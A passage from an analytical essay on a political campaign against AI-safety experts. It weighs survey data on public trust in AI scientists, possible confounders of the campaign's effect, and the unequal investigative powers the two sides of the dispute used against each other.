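Americans trusted AI scientists less than other scientists well before Sacks began his campaign. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,555 adults in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness in 2025, against 3.56 for scientists in general. Their lowest score, 2.33, was for avoiding unintended consequences.

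The fight over SB 1047 and the Gray Swan dispute both took place between the two surveys, but overall perceptions of AI scientists did not change significantly. Presumably few members of the public followed either, so this is only weak evidence that the accusations were harmless.

Liberals and conservatives also differed much less over AI scientists than over other scientists. On the study's overall measure, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, down from 0.48 the year before. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025 just before Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", found that AI was not a polarized issue. Trust that scientists would keep the public's interests in mind did differ by party, and the survey reported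 similar trends in 2022.

"AI scientists" could include both university professors and OpenAI employees, and polls that separate the two tend to show more trust in the professors. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), conducted in June 2026, found that independent scientists were the most trusted group and that chief executives were not trusted. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that university and nonprofit researchers were among the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety, though one adult in five trusted nobody. The institute is a party to the dispute, but the other survey had a similar result.

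Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gave AI companies a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, meaning distrust outweighed trust by 14 points. Large technology companies scored −18 and news organizations −22. These surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether trust in outside experts rose or fell. But they suggest why critics try so hard to tie outside experts to Anthropic, since the public trusts independent scientists partly because they aren't companies.

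### Appointments and other causes

No outside expert in the ten cases is known to have lost their main job because of the criticism. Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute a month after the report of a staff revolt against him. Hendrycks was still running his center the following spring. Horizon's fellowship expanded, and OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate its own accident.

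Many of these decisions came from people who already sympathized with the experts, so they are weak evidence of the experts' standing among skeptics. They also leave out anyone a committee quietly decided not to invite. Comparing how many invitations to testify experts received before and after each accusation would be a better measure. Li had the most prominent role in an official report, leading California's expert group while still running World Labs.

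The change of government in January 2025 makes the federal record hard to interpret. President Trump repealed Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, and people who had helped with it would have lost influence whatever the press had written about their funding. One could compare them with Biden's advisers on subjects such as labor or civil rights, whom nobody had accused of belonging to a movement. If both groups lost access equally, the election is a more likely cause than the funding criticism.

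The accidents of 2026 create the opposite problem, because they made the experts' warnings more believable while officials were attacking the experts. Suppose the accidents raised trust in outside experts by six points among voters of both parties, and the campaign lowered it by four points among Republicans only. Trust would rise by six points among Democrats and two among Republicans. A national poll would show an increase, and the campaign would look like a failure even though it had worked on its intended audience. Repeating the survey by Walter and colleagues would help, because a wider gap between liberals and conservatives than in 2025 would suggest that the campaign had an effect.

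Americans' attitudes toward AI also worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, according to Gallup (2026), and young adults became especially skeptical. People who have come to distrust AI more may believe warnings about it more readily, even if their opinion of the people giving them hasn't changed.

Forlini reports a worry that the attacks could break up the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. That would be a serious harm even if no expert lost a post. Effective altruism seems to be recovering from the fraud of its former donor Sam Bankman-Fried. Robinson said the movement was "on an up", and cited attendance at its October 2026 conference in New York. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and high attendance isn't evidence that officials trust the attendees.

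### Who investigated whom

Both sides faced scrutiny, but from different people with different powers.

| Investigator | Target | Power used | Burden on the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News outlets | Both sides | Questions, public records | Could decline to answer |
| House Science Committee leaders | NIST, over research grants | A letter | Staff time |
| Senator Ted Cruz | RAND, GovAI | Letters requesting documents | Two or three weeks to reply |
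| OpenAI | At least seven nonprofits | Subpoenas | Legal fees |
| Office of Government Ethics | Sacks | Terms of his government post | His firm had to sell some AI holdings |
| Campaign Legal Center | Two super PACs in Leading the Future's network | Complaint to the election regulator | Possible penalties |

Only OpenAI and the ethics office used powers that their targets could not ignore. The ethics office took more from its target, since it made a venture capital firm sell investments. But Sacks could expect such rules when he chose to enter government, while Encode had not accepted any by opposing OpenAI's restructuring.

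Resources were also unequal. Before 2026, the largest technology companies spent hundreds of times as much on federal lobbying as the Future of Life Institute. A company could afford both to answer questions about its own interests and to pay people to research its critics, but few of the nonprofits could.

It is harder to establish whether the press treated the two sides differently. A fair count would check whether each article that quoted someone on a particular bill mentioned that person's interest. Two of the five Fortune pieces that introduced Li in 2024 mentioned her company, but five pieces in one outlet are too few to show a bias. The tone of some coverage is easier to judge. AFP notes that the New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and that the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

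The difference in scrutiny comes partly from the available records. American charities file public tax returns that list their grants, which let Nirit Weiss-Blatt map the safety movement's funding. Private venture capital firms publish nothing comparable about their investors or the academics they consult. Companies' interests are also more obvious. Readers already know that Meta sells technology and can discount what its chief scientist says about a bill. Neither explanation applies to Li, whom most readers knew as an academic.
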